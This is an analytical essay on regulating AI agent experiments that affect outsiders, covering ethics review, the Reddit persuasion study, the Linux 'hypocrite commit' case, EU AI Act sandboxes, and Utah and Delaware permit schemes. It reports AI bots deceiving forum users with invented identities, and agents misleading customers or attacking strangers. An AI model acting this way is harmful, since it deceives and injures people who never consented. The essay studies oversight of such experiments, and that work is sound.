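The Common Rule covers research conducted or sponsored by a federal agency that has adopted it. Many universities choose to apply it to all their research. It does not cover hobbyists, most artists or companies that pay for their own studies, though companies testing drugs or medical devices must follow similar Food and Drug Administration rules. In Maryland, a 2002 state law requires anyone who does research on people there to follow the federal rules, whoever pays.

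Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* recalls that academics, lawyers and politicians criticised Facebook in 2014 for secretly altering users' news feeds to see how friends' posts affected their moods. A Cornell professor had worked on the study, but Cornell's board did not review it. The board concluded that he was not engaged in human research, because Facebook had run the experiment and he saw only the results.

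An anonymous operator like the one behind MJ Rathbun would not normally need anyone's approval, and neither would an AI company testing its own agent. Ethics boards are therefore most likely to review experiments by researchers who already have colleagues, supervisors and a reputation to protect.

### Harm that a board may overlook

Suppose the conference agent can't find a main speaker, so it falsely announces that a well-known professor has accepted. A rival conference then withdraws its invitation to her. The study has harmed her more than it harmed any of its human subjects, but she is probably not a human subject herself, because the agent never emailed her and the team collected no information from her.

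SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, calls people in this position "non-subjects". In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), it noted that researchers must report unanticipated problems involving risks to "subjects or others", but that the criteria for approving a study don't mention non-subjects. It recommended that ethics boards identify and reduce the risks to them anyway, and consider how likely, serious and foreseeable the harm is and how directly the research would cause it.

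One of the committee's examples is a study in which people wear cameras or microphones in public and record whoever is nearby. An agent creates much the same problem, because the researcher can't list in advance everyone it will affect.

Some people object that boards are already overloaded and that this would be "mission creep". SACHRP, whose recommendations are only advisory, responded by limiting the duty to risks greater than minimal. That limit is sensible for a medical trial but suits agents badly, because they can do a very small harm to a very large number of people. An agent that wastes ten minutes of a thousand strangers' time takes nearly 170 hours in total, though each stranger suffers no more than an ordinary annoyance.

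The other gap is in how boards treat harm that occurs after the study. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, boards should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among its risks. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example. This rule helps stop a board from blocking a study because its members dislike where the findings might lead. But it also means that if a paper explains how to make an agent more persuasive, the board should ignore the chance that a fraudster will use it. The board still counts the importance of the knowledge as a benefit, so weighing risks against benefits favours approval.

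The exclusion doesn't cover every later harm. If an agent leaves malicious code on a public website and someone runs it six months afterwards, the harm comes from the experiment itself, not from people applying its findings, so a board can and should consider it.

### The Reddit experiment

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which has nearly four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich used AI to write replies to 1,061 posts without telling the forum's members.

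The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. Software picked posts that a model could answer without recent news and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. The third condition used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the software produced 16 candidate replies, and a judge model chose one through a knockout tournament.

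More than half of the posts were later deleted, which left 478 for the analysis:

| Who wrote the reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval | Compared with human commenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 6.7 times |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 6.2 times |
| AI, trained on the forum's style | 9.0% | 5–14% | 3.3 times |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2–3% | – |

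The team counted 137 deltas across all 1,783 of the bots' comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. If each delta came from a different post, the bots earned deltas on about 13% of all 1,061 posts. That is close to the average in the table, so leaving out the deleted posts probably didn't produce the result.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because the team randomised posts only among the three AI conditions. Human commenters chose what to answer and how much effort to make, and none could submit the best of 16 attempts. Still, these differences alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap, and the most persuasive AI replies did better than about 98% of the forum's experienced debaters.

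Guessing people's personal details added very little to the replies' persuasiveness. If the three groups were about equal in size, personalisation could have made the replies anything from 7 percentage points less persuasive to 10 points more, so the most intrusive part of the study was also the least informative. The prompt for this part falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about privacy, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

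Having a person approve each step is a weak safeguard if that person already believes the experiment is fine. In an AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users, a researcher read every comment to make sure it was harmless, so the bots were less independent than an autonomous agent. The comments that passed included one from a bot posing as a male rape victim and another from a bot posing as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that a third bot claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

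#### What the committee had advised

The university's ethics committee received an application in April 2024 for four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The committee called the one study that involved bots in online forums "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but it had no power to enforce this advice.

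The researchers went ahead on a forum that bans undisclosed AI comments. They nevertheless wrote in their draft that the committee had approved the study, and gave the forum's moderators an approval number. According to CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the researchers also switched from arguments based on people's values to personalised ones during the experiment without consulting the committee.

The university later said that the researchers were responsible for the experiment because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting it. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she didn't yet know whether to investigate the university or individuals. An outsider with a complaint would have had the same difficulty working out who was responsible.

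#### The complaint and its outcome

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum in late April. Thirteen of the bots' accounts were still active, and Reddit had already removed others for breaking its terms. The platform had therefore noticed something wrong with some of the bots, which undercuts the draft's conclusion that such bots could blend into a community. The team had inferred this after reporting that no user had ever suspected AI.

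The moderators asked the university to apologise, review its approval process, advise against publication, and in future require researchers to get moderators' permission before interacting with users. They said they would have refused permission for this study. The committee's chair replied that the lead researcher had received a formal warning, but that the risks were minimal and the insights too important to suppress.

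Reddit banned all the accounts, and its chief lawyer said the company would send the university and the researchers formal legal demands. Within days, the university said the researchers had decided not to publish, and they later apologised.

The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that members would no longer trust that they were talking to people. Such a loss of trust harms the whole forum, including millions of members whose posts the bots never answered. The team did not study those members, so an ethics board that considered only the study's subjects would have missed the harm to them.

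The Common Rule did not apply in Zurich, but its conditions for waiving consent are a useful test of the study:

| Condition for a waiver | Did the Reddit experiment meet it? |
|---|---|
| No more than minimal risk | Doubtful, since bots told invented stories of abuse to people discussing sexual violence |
| Impracticable without a waiver | Partly: warning users would have spoiled the result, but asking the moderators would not |
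| Identifiable private information only if necessary | Unclear, because the posts were public but the guesses about their authors were not |
| No harm to rights or welfare | Doubtful, because of the secret profiling |
| Information afterwards | Only partly: the researchers told the moderators, who told the users |

A bioethicist interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) suggested a similar checklist, which also requires researchers to let people withdraw their data once they learn of the study.

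The second condition matters most for agents, because nearly every operator can say that a warning would spoil the experiment. But a study that people would refuse to join is different from one that consent would ruin. As a commenter on Retraction Watch put it, "They will say no" is never an acceptable reason for failing to ask. A refusal from the moderators would have inconvenienced the researchers, but it would not have made persuasion impossible to study. They could have looked for another forum, or set one up and told its members that some accounts might be AI.

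The experiment did show something new, although the moderators said it did not. Most earlier studies used paid volunteers who knew that researchers were watching, and people arguing about their own opinions may react differently. But a forum that had agreed to occasional undisclosed tests could have provided much of the same evidence.

### Flawed patches for Linux

In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu of the University of Minnesota argued that someone can slip a security hole into open-source software by disguising it as a small repair. They called such a change a "hypocrite commit". In August 2020, they tried the idea on the kernel, or core, of Linux, which runs on billions of devices.

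University of Minnesota researchers sent the Linux maintainers five patches from two false identities, according to an LWN article quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. One was an honest repair sent from the wrong account, and another was supposed to contain a bug but turned out to be correct. The maintainers accepted none of the three that did contain bugs, though not always because they had spotted the bug. Three patches are too few to show how well the maintainers catch such attacks. Even if they normally accepted half of such patches, they would reject three in a row one time in eight.

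The researchers consulted their board only after people who had read the paper's abstract criticised the study, according to the University of Minnesota's *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*. The board decided that the work was not human research and gave them an exemption letter. The researchers argued that they had studied how a community handles patches, not the individuals in it, and had collected no personal data.

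This is the "about whom" argument again, and it isn't convincing here because the process the researchers studied consisted of people reading emails and deciding what to do. The researchers learned about it by writing to those people under false names. They concluded that they should not have trusted their own judgement about what counts as human research.

Readers of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) argued about whether any of this was serious. One of the academics who had first complained wrote that wasting people's time harms them if they haven't agreed to it. Another reader objected that by this standard, anyone who posts a provocative comment to see the reaction would need an ethics committee, and added that his employer regularly sends staff fake phishing emails. A third reader answered that an employer has authorised such a test and that its staff have probably accepted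 monitoring as a condition of work. Nobody with authority over the kernel had authorised the UMN experiment.

#### The cost of rechecking

In April 2021, another batch of poor patches arrived from the university. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, thought it was another experiment, refused all contributions from the university and began removing its earlier ones. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later found that the April patches were honest mistakes.

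By then the maintainers no longer knew which of the university's patches to trust. They rechecked 435 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum* reports that 349 were correct and 39 needed fixing. Most of the other 47 no longer mattered or had already been fixed. The advisory board thanked 85 developers for the work. Even at half an hour per patch, the recheck would have taken about 218 hours, or more than five working weeks.

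None of the deliberately flawed code reached the main kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. The three bad patches did little damage, and nearly all the harm came from lost trust. The recheck led to repairs of honest mistakes, but the maintainers had not chosen to spend their spring on it.

Suspicion also fell on contributors at the university who had sent only honest code and had no part in the experiment. Kees Cook (2021), in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, acknowledged that a notice from the project could have distinguished more clearly between malicious changes and valid fixes.

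The researchers withdrew the paper. In *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), their department at the University of Minnesota apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project. The Linux kernel project has since published guidelines that require researchers to get developers' explicit agreement before experimenting on them.

Agents could make this kind of burden much larger. Two people sent five patches to one project, but an agent can send code to dozens of projects in a week. If the submissions turn out to have been an experiment, each project's maintainers may have to recheck everything the agent touched.

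### What the Menlo Report adds

The US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report in 2012 as an ethical guide for research on computers and networks. It takes three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, which is the basis of the Common Rule. Respect for persons requires consent, beneficence means doing as little harm and as much good as possible, and justice means sharing the burdens and benefits fairly. The Menlo Report adds a fourth principle, respect for law and public interest.

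The Menlo Report's main advantage for agent experiments is that it covers more than human subjects. It recognises that computing research can hurt people through their machines, even if the researcher never deals with them. It therefore asks researchers to work out before they start who might be affected, including people who are not the target of the research, and to plan how they would limit any harm that occurs. Under this approach, the Linux maintainers would count whether or not they were technically subjects, and so would the professor whom the conference agent named as a speaker.

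The Reddit study would have had trouble meeting the fourth principle, because the researchers knew they were breaking the forum's rules. Red-teamers could object that the principle also rules out useful tests that breach a company's terms of service. The report does allow for laws that conflict with each other or with the public interest, but researchers should then have an ethical justification and be prepared to accept responsibility for the consequences, which is nearly the opposite of asking for immunity.

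The Menlo Report is guidance that no one is required to follow. Academic conferences can reject papers that ignore it, but that gives artists and companies little reason to comply if they don't want to publish there.

### Reviewing an experiment that makes its own plans

Most reforms proposed after the Reddit experiment would have researchers ask communities first. The moderators wanted universities to require this, and the Zurich committee promised to review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before future experiments. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which defends the right to study technology's effects on society, pointed researchers to existing guides, including the Association of Internet Researchers' ethical guidelines.

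Asking moderators for permission is practical because they can know about a test while the members behave naturally. But it could also let the moderators of a badly run forum veto research into its failings. This objection is fair but applies mainly to experiments, since researchers could still observe a forum's public activity. A review board could also allow an exception if the moderators themselves were the problem.

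The Retraction Watch commenter who rejected "They will say no" as an excuse also borrowed the ethicist Sissela Bok's idea that people can consent to a type of secret without knowing the details. A forum could ask its members whether they would accept a few undisclosed AI accounts each year, if researchers revealed them afterwards. This resembles the Common Rule's condition for exempting deception. It would work well for a forum with a stable membership, but not for an agent that writes to strangers.

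Telling people afterwards, as the bioethicist in Horizons recommended, is also harder with an agent. An operator with complete logs can write to everyone the agent emailed, but nobody can trace everyone who read an agent's blog post and believed it.

These proposals assume that researchers decide what will happen and a board then approves it. Under the Common Rule, researchers can't change an approved study without the board's agreement, except to remove an immediate danger. The Reddit team broke a similar expectation when it switched to personalised arguments. People made that decision, whereas an agent could make the same change without anyone noticing.

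A board could deal with this by approving limits, such as whom the agent may contact and whether it may publish anything, instead of individual steps. The researchers would have to stop and report if the agent crossed a limit. Approval should also lapse when the researchers change the model, since the UK's AI Security Institute got into trouble partly by carrying over a judgement it had made about weaker models.

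### Approval as a condition of immunity

Ethics approval gives researchers no legal immunity. The Common Rule does not lift liability. It leaves in place any state law that protects subjects further, and it forbids consent forms that make subjects waive negligence claims. In *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001), Maryland's highest court ruled that negligence claims on behalf of two children over a study of lead paint in homes could proceed, even though Johns Hopkins University's review board had approved the study.

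A researcher can cite an ethics committee's approval as a sign of care, but an opponent can use the committee's advice to argue the opposite. If Reddit had sued the Zurich team, its lawyers could have quoted the committee's advice to follow the platform's rules.

A legislature could grant immunity to experimenters who get an ethics board's approval first. This would solve one problem with safe harbours for good faith, which is that anyone can claim good faith after something goes wrong. The experimenter would have to write down the purpose, risks and precautions, and the board would have to read them before the agent started.

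The most obvious objection to ethics review is delay. Developers release new models every few months, so a slow board might approve an experiment on a model that few people still use. For most public experiments, though, waiting a few weeks would do little harm, and a board could approve a set of limits once and reuse it. Delay is a more serious problem for someone investigating an ongoing attack.

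Boards may also be too cautious, because they get blamed when an approved study goes wrong and get little credit when one goes well. Minnesota's board was not cautious enough, but studies that boards wrongly refuse rarely make the news. Over-caution would do less damage under a safe harbour than under compulsory permits, because an experimenter whom the board turned down could still go ahead at their own risk.

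Some computer scientists worry more about review boards' lack of expertise. In *Malicious commits to Linux kernel as part of university study*, an academic in Santiago compared the Linux experiment to cutting a bus's brakes to see when the passengers find out. He doubted that the researchers understood the kernel's mailing list well enough to explain their study to a board. A board that relies on such an explanation can't understand the study much better than the researchers do. But boards can bring in outside experts. The Zurich committee also identified the main problems with the Reddit study in advance, though it had no power to make anyone act on them.

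Artists and independent red-teamers could pay one of the commercial boards that already review medical research. These boards earn fees from the people whose plans they judge, and applicants can try another board if one rejects them. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office sent three boards a plan to test a fictitious surgical gel. Two rejected it as too dangerous, and the third approved it. If approval also brought immunity, applicants would have even more reason to look for a lenient board.

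Outsiders have the strongest objection, because an American board needs only five members and none of them represents the people an agent might harm. If the board's approval blocked lawsuits, it could take away the professor's right to sue before she had heard of the study. Approval could more reasonably help protect researchers from prosecution, or from losing their accounts with a developer, without affecting claims for compensation. Even that protection should depend on keeping to the approved plan, so the Reddit team would have lost it when it switched to personalised arguments.

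## Real-world testing under a regulator's permit

Unlike an ethics review board, a regulator can relax the rules it enforces, inspect a trial while it runs and order it to stop. An experimenter applying for a permit discloses what the AI system will do, whom it might affect and how the trial will end. The regulator then sets limits, relaxes particular rules and receives reports until the trial is over. The experimenter knows beforehand what is allowed, rather than having to wait for a court to rule on a public-interest defence.

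However, a regulator can relax only its own rules. Like a developer, it can't waive other people's legal claims. Permits are therefore most useful for trials that a specific regulation blocks. Few of the agent experiments by artists and red-teamers were of that kind.

### Research inside and outside the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act excludes some research. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's text as amended in July. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market or into use, but not testing in real-world conditions.

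That exception appears only in Article 2(8), so a university that builds an agent purely for science could argue that Article 2(6) still excludes the agent when it writes to strangers. The argument is weaker if the agent runs on a commercial model, because the model's developer made it to sell. A company that tests a prototype shopping assistant on the public can't use either exclusion.

The Act's duties on users also don't apply to people who use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity". A hobbyist like MJ Rathbun's operator might qualify, but a professional artist probably wouldn't. An experimenter outside the Act still has to obey every other law and owes outsiders the same compensation.

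### What a European sandbox lifts

In a regulatory sandbox under Article 57, a provider and a national authority agree on a written plan for a limited trial, which can include real-world testing. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. An operator who assembles an agent from a rented model, an email account and a set of instructions could well count as its provider.

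Providers who follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoid fines under the Act, but they are still liable for damage to third parties. If other regulators helped to supervise the trial and gave guidance, they can't impose fines under their own laws either. The authority can suspend the trial if it finds a serious risk that the provider can't reduce.

The protection from fines is worth less than it appears, because most of the Act's duties begin only when a system goes on the market or into use, and a sandbox trial happens before then. The protection matters more under data protection law, which applies as soon as a developer handles personal data. Many providers will probably value the authority's advice and exit report more than the protection from fines, and the report can speed up later approval.

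The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended these rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and its new testing provisions have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. Member states now have until 2 August 2027 to open a sandbox, a year longer than before. The EU's AI Office may also run one, mainly for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. That would suit an agent from OpenAI or Google better than one an artist built on another company's model.

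### Testing outside a sandbox

Article 60 lets providers test high-risk AI systems on the public without joining a sandbox. High-risk systems include those for listed uses, such as recruitment and border control, and those in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The 2026 amendments extended Article 60 to many of these products, and a new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for others. The main conditions are:

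- the national authority approves a testing plan, and in some countries it gives approval automatically if it doesn't answer within 30 days;
- the test lasts no more than six months, with one possible extension of six months;
- the people taking part give informed consent and can withdraw at any time;
- qualified people oversee the test;
- the provider can reverse or disregard what the system decides; and
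- the provider reports serious incidents and, if it can't reduce the danger immediately, suspends the test.

Under Article 61, the provider must tell participants beforehand what the test is for, how long it lasts, what inconvenience it may cause and how to have a decision reversed. Each participant gets a dated copy of the consent. Authorities can inspect the test without warning. The provider is liable for any damage.

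In return, the provider can test a system before it meets all the requirements for sale. This benefit is small for now, because the amendments postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products. For about sixteen months, a company that puts a listed system on sale may face fewer requirements under the Act than one that asks to test it first.

#### An agent with no fixed purpose

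These rules are poorly suited to an agent that roams the web. Writing a blog, haggling with shops and fixing other people's software are not on the high-risk list, so an operator can't get an Article 60 permit for them and in most cases doesn't need one. The Act is unclear about how to treat a system that is not high-risk when it is tested in the real world outside a sandbox, though duties such as telling people they are dealing with an AI may still apply.

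The Act also defines real-world testing narrowly. The provider must test the system for its "intended purpose", to gather reliable data and check that the system complies with the Act. Someone who releases an agent to see what it will do has no intended purpose to test. A recruitment agent fits the definition much better, because its provider can name the employers, the applicants and the decisions involved.

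Protecting people outside the test is the bigger problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 60* reproduces a definition of "subject" as a person who participates in the test, and only subjects have to consent. Someone whom an agent falsely accuses in a blog post has not participated in the test, so this reading protects too few people. If everyone the agent writes to does count as a subject, the operator needs their consent before the agent has decided whom to contact, which would stop almost any agent that chooses its own contacts.

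An operator would also struggle to show that the agent's decisions are reversible, because readers can't be made to forget an accusation the way a shop can refund a payment. The serious incidents that must be reported include death, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If an agent pestered a volunteer programmer for a week, the operator would probably not have to report it, but might have to report misuse of his personal data.

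### Utah's agreements with AI companies

Utah has more experience with AI permits than most places. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024, signs agreements that adjust or waive a particular state rule for one company. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that enforces the rule must also sign. A trial can last 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions.

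The first participants included ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI then got agreements to renew prescriptions. Nolla Health may diagnose and treat mild acne, and Expect Fitness may assess patients and deliver physical therapy exercises.

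The companies gain independence in stages. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a doctor must review each of Legion Health's first 250 requests before it goes to a pharmacy, and the doctor and the AI must agree more than 98% of the time. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards, and agreement must exceed 99%. After that, doctors check a random sample each month.

Legion can therefore pass the first stage with no more than four disagreements. The test is a sensible way to catch frequent mistakes but is weak at catching rare ones. A system that made a dangerous error once in 250 requests on average would still have a 37% chance of getting through the first stage without making one. The office later raised the standard for Doctronic by requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines instead of 250 in total.

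Early results from Doctronic were encouraging. According to *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the state medical board, doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and the AI tended to be too cautious. The slides don't give the number of cases, and agreement with doctors doesn't establish that patients had good results, but the state had begun an independent evaluation.

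On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial. The state refused the next day, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that doctors were still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That was a good reason not to stop immediately, but it did not answer the board's worry about the later stages. The office has since worked with a special group from the board, and says that outside evaluators will examine all new proposals.

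Utah's agreements give the companies no protection from lawsuits. They must carry insurance or cover the risk themselves, and they can't use their terms to broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. But we can learn little from these trials about harm to outsiders, because nearly everyone affected is a patient who chose the service. An agent that contacts strangers would be a much harder test of the permit model.

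### Delaware's plan for companies run by agents

Delaware is considering permits for agents that run whole businesses. Delaware News (2025) reported in July that the state's AI Commission would draft legislation by January 2026. The public draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June. Legislators don't expect to consider it until 2027, according to Spotlight Delaware, so the state has not issued any permits.

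The draft would create a new kind of company that an agent manages and a single owner funds. The company could own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Applicants would have to describe the risks to customers and to people who never deal with the company, explain how they would wind the test down, and swear that they can shut the agent off. They would also have to report harmful events promptly. A committee would normally decide on each application within 30 days, and the programme would end after 30 months.

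In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that agents will do business anyway, so it is better to give them a legal identity that people can sue. They think these businesses will otherwise move abroad, out of the courts' reach. This is plausible for owners who want to hide, but they are also the least likely to apply for supervision.

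The draft states that applicants get no immunity from civil damages, and criminal and consumer protection law would apply in full. But the owner would not usually have to pay the agent company's debts, unless the owner had underfunded it or used it for fraud or a deliberate breach of the law. Suppose the company holds $10,000 and a court orders it to pay $50,000 to a shop assistant whom its agent defamed. She might never receive the other $40,000, unless she could show that $10,000 was too little funding from the start.

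The draft also protects outsiders less carefully than customers. Applicants must describe the risks to both, but the committee only has to decide whether the plan protects the company's "counterparties", meaning those who do business with it. Adding outsiders to that test would be an easy fix.

| | EU sandbox | EU test outside a sandbox | Utah | Delaware draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Providers of AI systems | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Anyone using or planning to use AI in the state | Delaware companies and other organisations |
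| Longest trial | As agreed in the plan | Six months, plus six | 12 months, plus up to 24 | Until the programme ends after 30 months |
| What the permit lifts | Administrative fines | The need to meet the high-risk requirements first | Named state rules | Named state rules, and most of the owner's liability for the company's debts |
| Can outsiders still sue? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but often only the agent's company |

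A federal version could go further. A bill Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025 would let AI developers get waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to Hooper Lundy. Cruz will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session starts in January.

### A shop run by an agent for three months

Suppose two artists want an agent to run a small online poster shop from March to May, to learn whether it will start to mislead customers when sales are poor. They form a company because the Delaware draft excludes individuals, then apply for a permit. A good application would combine Delaware's form with some of the European and Utah conditions.

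The application sets limits that software outside the agent enforces. The agent can spend up to $3,000 in total and up to $200 at a time. It can email only four suppliers who have agreed to take part and customers who write to the shop first. It can't open accounts, post reviews or publish anything except product descriptions, and one of the artists approves those.

Customers see a notice when they enter the shop and again before they pay. It says that an AI agent runs the shop as a test until 31 May and that the state has authorised the test but doesn't endorse it, and it tells them where to complain. Delaware would require roughly these disclosures. Following the European rules, the artists also ask customers for consent and let them withdraw it later. Customers who refuse can order from a person, and anyone can return a poster for a full refund.

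One of the artists approves each of the agent's first 250 messages and orders. If the artists had to correct no more than four, the agent can then act without approval. If the shop handles 20 messages and orders a day, about 1,590 remain. Suppose the agent misleads someone in one out of every 200 of these, or about eight times. If the artists checked a random 5% of them, they would miss all eight about two times in three. They should therefore review everything the agent does each day, which is manageable in a shop this small.

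Under the stopping rule, software cuts the agent off as soon as it tries to contact anyone not on its list, exceed its budget or open an account. The artists stop it the first time it tells a customer or supplier a serious lie. They report each stop to the regulator within a day and restart only with permission, and a second stop ends the trial. They watch most closely when the shop has sold nothing for several days, since agents in earlier experiments behaved worst when they were stuck.

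When the trial ends, the artists cancel the agent's passwords, fill or refund the remaining orders, and keep the complaints address open for six months. The application shows that the company has enough money for this from the start.

This experiment would be safe but would have three weaknesses. Customers who know about the test may be more suspicious or more forgiving than usual. The agent may read the notices on its own website, suspect a test, and behave better than it otherwise would. The limits would also prevent the artists from learning how it treats strangers. They would still learn whether it lies to customers to save a failing business, which would be useful to anyone thinking of giving an agent that job.

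The artists may have little reason to seek a permit. They could run the same shop through an ordinary company that they manage themselves, and most of the same laws would apply. Two members of Delaware's AI Commission told Spotlight Delaware that they couldn't foresee which regulations applicants would want waived. In Europe, the shop would not qualify for an Article 60 permit because selling posters isn't a high-risk use. A sandbox might accept it, since running a shop is a clear intended purpose.

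### Whether permits would work for independent experimenters

Permits can be slow. The EU's detailed rules must require sandbox authorities to answer applicants within three months, and Utah expects most clinical applicants to revise their proposals several times. As with ethics review, the model may be out of date by then. A decision in 30 days, as Delaware plans, would be quick enough for most experiments. Automatic approval under Article 60 is also quick, but it lets a test go ahead when nobody has read the plan. Refusing applications that the authority hasn't considered would protect outsiders better.

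Individuals and artists are also at a disadvantage. The EU lets individual providers apply and generally makes its sandboxes free for small businesses, but it designed them for products on their way to market. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks applicants for a product demonstration, a privacy policy and an insurance policy. The Delaware draft bans individuals from applying. An artist could get around this by forming a company, though proving that the company has enough money may be harder.

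These permits are optional, so an artist who can't get one can still run a lawful experiment, but the people with the least money also get the least protection. A university or gallery could apply on an artist's behalf and supervise the work. That would help artists with good connections and give the regulator an organisation to hold responsible.

A regulator may also become too friendly with the companies it supervises, and the Delaware plan gives some grounds for this worry. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the plan was written by the official who would run the programme and the founder of the firm building it. Spotlight Delaware reported that the official, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has also called a successful new type of company "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". She and the governor would choose six of the committee's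 ten voting members and could dismiss them at any time. The draft would also exempt the committee's decisions from judicial review under the state's administrative procedures law.

None of this proves that the committee would approve bad experiments, and the attorney general and the chief justice would also have votes. But outsiders need a way to challenge a decision that puts them at risk. Utah is more open, because it publishes its agreements and the measures that companies must report. In the EU, an authority can publish a sandbox exit report only if the provider agrees. A regulator could reasonably keep trade secrets private, but it should have to disclose any harm to outsiders publicly.

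Staffing may be the most serious difficulty. Utah's slides asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. If the state approved them all, it would receive about 480 monthly reports a year from those companies alone. The EU missed its original deadline for national sandboxes, and its 2026 regulation calls for more staff at the AI Office. Regulators can charge fees and hire outside reviewers, as Delaware and Utah propose to do, but someone still has to notice when a trial goes wrong. AISI had expert staff and still took three days to discover that its agents were attacking strangers. A regulator that receives only monthly reports would usually find out much later, so the person watching the agent has to be able to stop it without waiting for the regulator.

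## Weighing what is learned against harm to outsiders, and deciding who pays

Regulators reviewing permit applications, ethics boards, and judges hearing a public-interest defence all have to decide whether an experiment is worth the risk to outsiders. They mostly rely on judgement. A rough calculation can't replace that, but it shows which facts matter most. It also separates the question of whether an experiment should happen from the question of who should pay if it goes wrong, which people often treat as one.

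### A simple test

A contained test can usually teach much of what a public experiment would. Only the rest counts in favour of going public, and the expected spillover harm counts against it:

*Net value of going public = (learning value in public − learning value in a contained test) − (number of runs × chance of harm per run × size of harm)*

Biologists have argued for a similar subtraction. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, discuss experiments that make flu viruses spread more easily between mammals. They cite the 1947 Nuremberg Code, which allows a medical experiment on people only if its results are "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". They therefore compare each dangerous experiment with what the same money would achieve if spent on safer methods. A public experiment with agents should likewise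 be compared with the best contained test that the same budget could buy.

Suppose a team wants to know how often a sales agent lies to strangers. The answer would be worth $60,000 to the companies and regulators who would use it if it came from a public experiment, and $45,000 if it came from a test on paid volunteers. The public experiment therefore adds $15,000. The team plans 200 runs, and in one run out of 50 the agent does about $500 of harm, perhaps by ordering goods that nobody pays for. The expected harm is 200 × 0.02 × $500, or $2,000. That leaves a net value of $13,000, so the team should go ahead.

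The result changes if, in one run out of 10,000, the agent also plants malicious code that spreads to other people's systems and does $5 million of harm. This adds 200 × 0.0001 × $5,000,000, or $100,000, to the expected harm. The net value falls to minus $87,000, so the team should stay with the volunteers.

The team would probably never discover its mistake, because there is a 98% chance that all 200 runs would pass without the large loss. The team would then conclude that its critics had worried about nothing. For the experiment to break even, the loss would have to occur less than about once in 77,000 runs. Proving that by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 230,000 runs without such a loss, so it is much easier to remove the agent's ability to upload code.

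Lipsitch and Galvani did a similar calculation with real data. They started from a conservative estimate of two accidental infections for every 1,000 years of laboratory work. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a nearly 20% chance of at least one infection. If one infection in ten led to extensive spread, the low end of the estimate they cite, the chance of extensive spread would be about 2%.

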